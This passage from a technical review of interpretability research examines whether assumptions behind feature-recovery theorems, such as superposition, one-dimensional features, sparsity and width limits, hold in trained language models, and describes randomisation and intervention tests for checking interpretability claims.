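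The main difficulty is the part of the weights that looks like noise. Its many small terms usually partly cancel, as interference between features does, but a proof that doesn't examine them individually must cover the case where they all add up. This makes the bound very loose over several steps. Cumulant propagation avoids the problem by treating these terms as random, so it produces an estimate rather than a proof.

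*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) later extended these proofs to networks that learn group operations, such as combining two permutations of five objects. Its proof ran about three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained models. When such a proof fails, the model may still be accurate, because the explanation may be incomplete or the bound too loose.

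## Which assumptions hold in large trained networks?

Large networks learn features, so theorems about the kernel regime describe them poorly. The feature-learning limit describes them better, but its fit worsens late in training. Activations look roughly like sparse sums of directions, but nobody knows how many features are active at once, and some features lie on circles or curves instead of along a line. Superposition theory's best-known numerical success is predicting how loss falls with width, but there are several other explanations for that relationship.

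### Are real networks wide enough?

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained networks of increasing width in the μP scaling, which permits feature learning. In the kernel limit, training would leave the distribution of inputs to a layer's activation functions unchanged. In residual networks trained on CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small images, this distribution was Gaussian before training and became shifted and clearly non-Gaussian. In transformers trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the distribution stayed close to Gaussian but differed from the initial one.

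This is evidence against the kernel limit for these networks, although it doesn't show how much the tangent kernel itself changed. Vyas and colleagues also cite several studies in which the kernel limit didn't adequately describe realistic deep networks. In Yang and Hu's Word2Vec experiment, the feature-learning limit solved more word analogies than the kernel limit did, and finite networks approached the feature-learning limit's score as they got wider.

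The trained distributions were almost the same at all large widths, as the feature-learning limit predicts. The loss curves, the scores for individual test examples and the transformers' attention patterns were also almost the same. A width of 128 was enough for this agreement in one pass through CIFAR-5m, about 512 in four passes through ImageNet, and about 4,000 in one pass through Wikitext-103. Language models reach such widths (GPT-3's is 12,288).

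But on ImageNet and text, narrower networks fell behind wider ones as training went on, so the width needed to match the limit grows with the length of training. Wikitext-103 has about 100 million words, while recent language models train on trillions. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks removed the chance variation between them, but a single wide network still did better. When networks saw the same images many times, their training error didn't converge even at the largest widths, though their test error did.

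Vyas and colleagues could not train an infinitely wide network, so they compared each network with the widest one they had. The agreement shows that behaviour converges as width grows, which is good but indirect evidence that the infinite-width limit describes large networks. The agreement is best early in training, so a theorem about the limit is more likely to apply then than to a finished model, which is what interpretability researchers usually study.

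### Does each feature have a single direction?

The theory of superposition gives each feature one direction, scaled by the feature's value. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) searches for features that need at least two dimensions. These features are irreducible, meaning that no rotation and shift splits them into independent features or into features that never occur together. Latitude and longitude together are reducible if they vary independently, and so is the breed of a dog if each breed has its own direction and only one breed occurs at a time.

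Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so two scores measure how close they come. The first is the smallest mutual information between two perpendicular axes over all rotations, which is zero for independent parts. The second is the largest share of points that fit in a thin straight band, which is high for features like dog breeds.

They sorted the directions of SAEs trained on GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters. Three clusters represent the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the two scores combined. They had already picked out the three clusters by eye, so the ranking is a check on the scores rather than an independent discovery.

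They then asked two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, questions such as which day is two days after Monday. In early layers, they moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. This changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole layer from a prompt about the other day. But a model can have these circles without being able to calculate with them. GPT-2 has them, yet it answers only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing.

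A circle lies in a plane, so activations can still have the form $Az$, with two values for each circular feature, and a linear probe can read both. But the two values are always active together and depend on each other, which violates the assumptions of most recovery theorems.

### A ring or seven separate states?

Under the strict definition, seven exact points on a circle are reducible, because a line through any two of them contains 2/7 of the data. It therefore matters whether the positions between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, which suggests that the ring is continuous.

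Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, ran a harder test of this by steering activations around the ring at a constant speed in layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B and measuring the effect near the end of the network. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. The network's sensitivity to small changes had seven minima, one at each day. The output changed more smoothly when they steered in a late layer instead, as an earlier study had reported. This was presumably because few layers remained to sharpen the differences.

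They also looked for something that the gaps might represent:

- **Time of day.** Clock times moved activations by at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved them about as far. Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, but steering equally far along a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.
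- **Uncertainty.** For prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", activations stayed close to one of the two days. As the odds became more even, they moved towards the centre of the ring rather than around it.
- **Ordinary text.** In 32,799 excerpts from web pages, activations for the same day were widely scattered. Most of the scatter came from shifts that the preceding text caused for all seven days alike. Subtracting these shifts reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius and left seven separate clusters.

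This is good evidence against a continuous ring, but it is not decisive, because the days have discrete names and part of the sensitivity pattern came from the output scores of those names. When Gupta and colleagues removed those scores, the pattern was weaker but still there. They also note that colours or other continuous quantities might behave differently.

The result partly supports the assumption that features are one-dimensional, since each day acts like its own direction, with a length that reflects confidence. But these directions are far from orthogonal. Neighbouring days on an evenly spaced ring have a cosine similarity of 0.62, whereas many of the recovery theorems assume overlaps close to zero. If Monday and Wednesday were both fully active, their sum would point exactly along Tuesday, with a length of 1.25. This overlap is harmless only if the plane rarely represents two days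 at once, which the uncertainty experiment suggests is the case.

Shi and colleagues describe toy models in which correlated features form similar rings and clusters. In these models, overlap between features that occur together can even help reconstruct them. A ring may therefore reflect the statistics of the training data, whether or not the network uses it to calculate.

### Features on curves

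In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model must track how many characters it has written. It represents these counts along a curve in a low-dimensional space, and SAE latents divide the curve into stretches, somewhat as place cells in an animal's brain divide up a room. Attention heads then twist the curve to estimate how much of the line is left. Interventions supported this account, and certain character sequences disrupted the count.

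This makes counting a problem for theorems about $Az$. People treat the character count as one quantity, but a dictionary represents it with a family of latents, and latents for neighbouring ranges of the count probably have similar directions. The number of latents therefore doesn't measure $M$, and latents with large overlaps need not be mistakes.

A smooth curve can also oversimplify how a model represents a quantity. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) measured how well the representation of character counts in layer 5 of a model matched an expected geometry. The $R^2$ was only 0.18 over the full range of 20 to 300 characters. Fine-tuning the model towards an ideal helix raised it to 0.34, but the model's line-breaking error was then 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 for a model fine-tuned on the task itself.

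These studies show that multidimensional and curved features exist, but not how common they are. Engels and colleagues found few that they could interpret. They don't know whether this is because such features are rare, because most have more than two dimensions, or because their method missed them.

### How sparse are activations, and what is left over?

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token (a word or part of a word), and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. On a sample of ten million tokens, about 2% of the latents in the smallest SAE never fired, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which leaves about 11.7 million working latents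 in the largest.

These figures show that a sparse description captures much of the activations, but they don't establish that the network has 300 active features ($k = 300$) or that $M = 11.7$ million. The number of active latents depends on the sparsity penalty, which the researchers choose. A stronger penalty gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction.

With these numbers, and leaving out constants, a layer would need a width of $k^2\ln M$, or about 1.5 million, for one linear map to read every combination. That is far beyond any layer in use. At GPT-3's width of 12,288, the same formula allows only about 27 active features. Reading typical combinations needs a width of order $k\ln M$, or about 4,900, which is realistic. So if real features are anywhere near as numerous and as active as these latents, only the average-case guarantees could apply.

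**Unexplained variance.** Theorems about exact decompositions assume no error, but these SAEs left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. If the 300 active latents contribute equally, 35% is as much variance as about 160 of them explain.

How much this remainder interferes with reading a feature depends on its structure, which can't be determined from the percentage alone. If the layer has 4,096 dimensions and the remainder spreads evenly over all of them, its typical size along any one direction is only about a fifth of an average active latent's, so reading the latent would still work well. If the remainder consists of missing features or curved structures, it may instead be concentrated along the directions someone wants to read.

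**Co-occurrence.** Counting how often two latents fire together gives a biased measure of how often the underlying features occur together. With absorption, for example, the "dog" latent stops firing on collies, so the "dog" and "collie" features seem not to occur together even though every collie is a dog.

Unequal feature frequencies are a problem even when features are uncorrelated. The guarantee of Chen and colleagues requires co-occurrence rates far below $1/\sqrt M$, which is 0.03% for 11.7 million features. Suppose features are independent and as unequal in frequency as words, so that the $i$-th most common is active on about $21/i$ of inputs and an average input has 300 active features. The roughly 70,000 most common features would then exceed the limit just because they are common. The theorem's assumption is therefore unlikely to hold for a whole language model, although the method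 may still work there.

### Does loss fall with width as predicted?

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used a toy model of superposition to predict how loss depends on a layer's width $d$. If the layer represents all the features and they overlap evenly, the squared overlaps are about $1/d$. Interference adds to the squared error in proportion to the squared overlap, so the loss should also fall as $1/d$. The frequencies of the features shouldn't affect this unless they are very unequal.

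To test this, they measured the loss of models from four open families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) on four text collections. The models had from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted

$$L = \frac{C}{d^{\alpha}} + L_0,$$

with the same $C$ and $\alpha$ for every model but a separate $L_0$ for each of the 16 combinations of family and collection. The fit gave $\alpha = 0.91 \pm 0.04$.

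| Setting | Exponent $\alpha$ |
|---|---|
| Toy model, frequencies fall exponentially | 1.01 ± 0.05 |
| Toy model, frequencies fall as a power law | 1.0 ± 0.1 |
| Toy model, frequencies fall linearly | 0.89 ± 0.05 |
| Four families of language models | 0.91 ± 0.04 |
| Chinchilla models, inferred from their parameter counts | 0.88 ± 0.06 |

The agreement does count against the possibility that a network represents only the most common features and ignores the rest. If it did, and the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature fell as $1/i^a$, the loss would fall with an exponent of about $a - 1$. Liu and colleagues found $a$ close to 1 for tokens, so that exponent would be near zero.

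Liu and colleagues connect their analysis to language models only through the output head, the last matrix, which turns the final activations into a score for each token. They treat each token as a feature and the matching row of this matrix as its direction. Their analysis leaves out features such as "the text is in French" and everything the earlier layers compute.

Superposition is also nearly automatic in the head. The head needs a row for every token the model might output, and with more than 50,000 rows in a few thousand dimensions, some of them must overlap. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, though the data were noisy. This is weak evidence that training arranged the rows, because random rows would show the same pattern.

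### Other ways to get the same exponent

Wider language models are usually deeper as well. If depth grows in proportion to width, any part of the loss that falls as one over depth looks exactly like a part that falls as one over width. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, therefore fitted separate terms for training time, width and depth:

$$L = \frac{c_\tau}{\tau^{1/3}} + \frac{c_d}{d} + \frac{c_\ell}{\ell} + L_0,$$

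where $\tau$ measures training time and $\ell$ is the number of layers.

The formula fit the Pythia models, but Liu and Gore call the evidence on width and depth less conclusive there because the models cover a limited range of sizes. After they excluded models with too little training data, the formula fit the Chinchilla models better than the Pythia models. They fixed the exponents in advance in both fits, so the results show that these exponents are compatible with the data, but not that other exponents would fit worse. They report that fits with free exponents also work well. In a third family, Farseer, width is exactly proportional to depth, so the width and depth terms can't be separated.

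If the formula is right, a fully trained language model would not be close to the infinite-width limit. With the best shape and the best balance between model size and data, limited data, finite width and finite depth would contribute to the removable loss in the ratio 3:2:1, so a third of that loss would come from finite width.

Other theories also predict that loss falls with width. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) use fixed random word vectors and the unequal frequencies of words to derive a scaling law that closely matches experiments on two text collections. Because the vectors are not learned, the match doesn't depend on training to arrange features well. Vyas and colleagues describe another source of the decline, the variance between networks with different starting weights, which also falls as one over width.

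Toy models don't always give an exponent of 1 either. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) found $1.30 \pm 0.01$ in a different model of superposition and described this as close agreement with earlier work. Doubling the width removes 59% of the width-limited loss if the exponent is 1.30, but only 47% if it is 0.91. If both results count as confirming the theory, the test is not very strict.

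Shi and colleagues conclude that the fits support an empirical connection but that its mechanism is not yet established, which seems right. A more informative experiment would change the overlaps while keeping width and depth fixed. Liu and colleagues did this in toy models by adjusting weight decay. In a language model, the theory would have to predict how much the loss changes when training pushes the rows of the output head closer together or further apart.

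### Planting a feature

To test a theorem about feature recovery on a particular network, a researcher can plant a feature whose direction and frequency are known. One way is to alter the inputs, as Farquhar and colleagues did by adding "Banana" or "Shed" to prompts. Another is to alter recorded activations:

1. Choose a random direction $v$ and a share of inputs on which the feature will be active.
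2. Add $zv$ to the activations on those inputs, with a different strength $z$ each time.
3. Train an SAE on the altered activations and check whether some latent points along $v$ and fires when $z$ is not zero.
4. Repeat with rarer features, or with features that tend to occur together with an existing latent.

The last step tests the assumptions. The recovery principle of Peng and colleagues implies that if recovery fails, it should fail first for rare features. The theorem of Chen and colleagues gives no guarantee when two features occur together too often, and the experiment tests whether their method fails in that case.

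Planted features are probably easier for an SAE to find than natural ones, because each has a single direction by design and is independent of everything else unless the researcher arranges otherwise. An SAE's failure to find a planted feature is therefore more informative than its success. Planting features in recorded activations also can't show whether the network uses what the SAE finds, since no later layer was trained to use the planted direction $v$.

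### Randomised networks as a null hypothesis

A method's score on a trained network means little unless compared with the score it gets when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.

Apply the method to the trained network and record its score $T$, such as a probe's accuracy. Then apply it to $B$ randomised copies and record their scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$. The p-value is

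$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies with } T_b \ge T}{B + 1}.$$

If the trained network were another random copy, its score would be equally likely to take any rank among the $B + 1$ scores. The chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less would then be at most 5%, however few copies there are. The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 copies and 0.0099 with 100. With a Bonferroni correction for testing 12 layers, a layer's p-value must be at most $0.05/12$ to be significant, which requires at least 239 copies.

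*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 randomised copies each:

| Task and model | What was randomised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | All weights | Every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from the random copies |
| Parts of speech, BERT | All weights | Only the middle layers beat the random copies |
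| Coordinates of places, Pythia-160M | Everything except the token embeddings | The final layers beat the random copies by about 25 standard deviations |

In the third task, the token embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered it to 0.38. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, although the improvement was real, at 25 standard deviations. Much of the model's apparent map of the world was therefore already in its embeddings.

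What a randomisation test shows depends on what is randomised. Randomising the later layers but keeping the embeddings shows what those layers add, and randomising a single block shows what that block adds. Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe can fit arbitrary labels. Rotating the activations tests whether a finding depends on individual neurons. Some of these tests need at most one extra run of the network, so they are practical for large models.

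A significant result rejects only the null hypothesis that was tested, so the proposed explanation can still be wrong. A trained network can beat its random copies for unrelated reasons, such as the fixed probe penalty that put the random copy of DINOv3 at a disadvantage. A non-significant result also doesn't prove that training added nothing, because the test may have too little power to detect a small difference.

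### Interventions that separate rival explanations

Comparing a trained network with random copies can't show which of two explanations is right if both fit the trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, to two neurons A and B, and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. A researcher deletes neurons by setting them to 0 to find which ones produce the output. Either neuron is enough on its own, so the circuit through A and the circuit through B both explain the output. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two circuits are the same size.

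Forcing a neuron to 1 when the input is 0 separates the explanations:

| Situation | Network | Only A matters | Only B matters | Both matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $X = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X = 0$, A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| $X = 0$, B forced to 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 |

The predictions in bold are wrong, so only the last explanation fits. If at least one candidate fits the network exactly, further interventions can only shorten the list of explanations that fit. But in this example we knew in advance which interventions to try. In a large network, backup pathways may matter only in certain contexts, and two incompatible algorithms can both pass every test a researcher thinks of, as Méloux and colleagues found even in a tiny network.

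### Predictions that could fail

Some assumptions can't be checked directly, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Researchers can still test a consequence of such an assumption, but the result is informative only if the consequence would probably be false without the assumption. The scaling exponent is weak evidence, because several theories lead to similar values. The weekday experiments by Gupta and colleagues are stronger evidence, because they could distinguish a continuous ring, in which positions between the days have intermediate meanings, from seven separate states, in which they don't.

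Cumulant propagation also relies on a testable assumption, that the covariances between neurons shrink as width increases. Anyone with activations from networks of several widths can measure whether this still holds after training.
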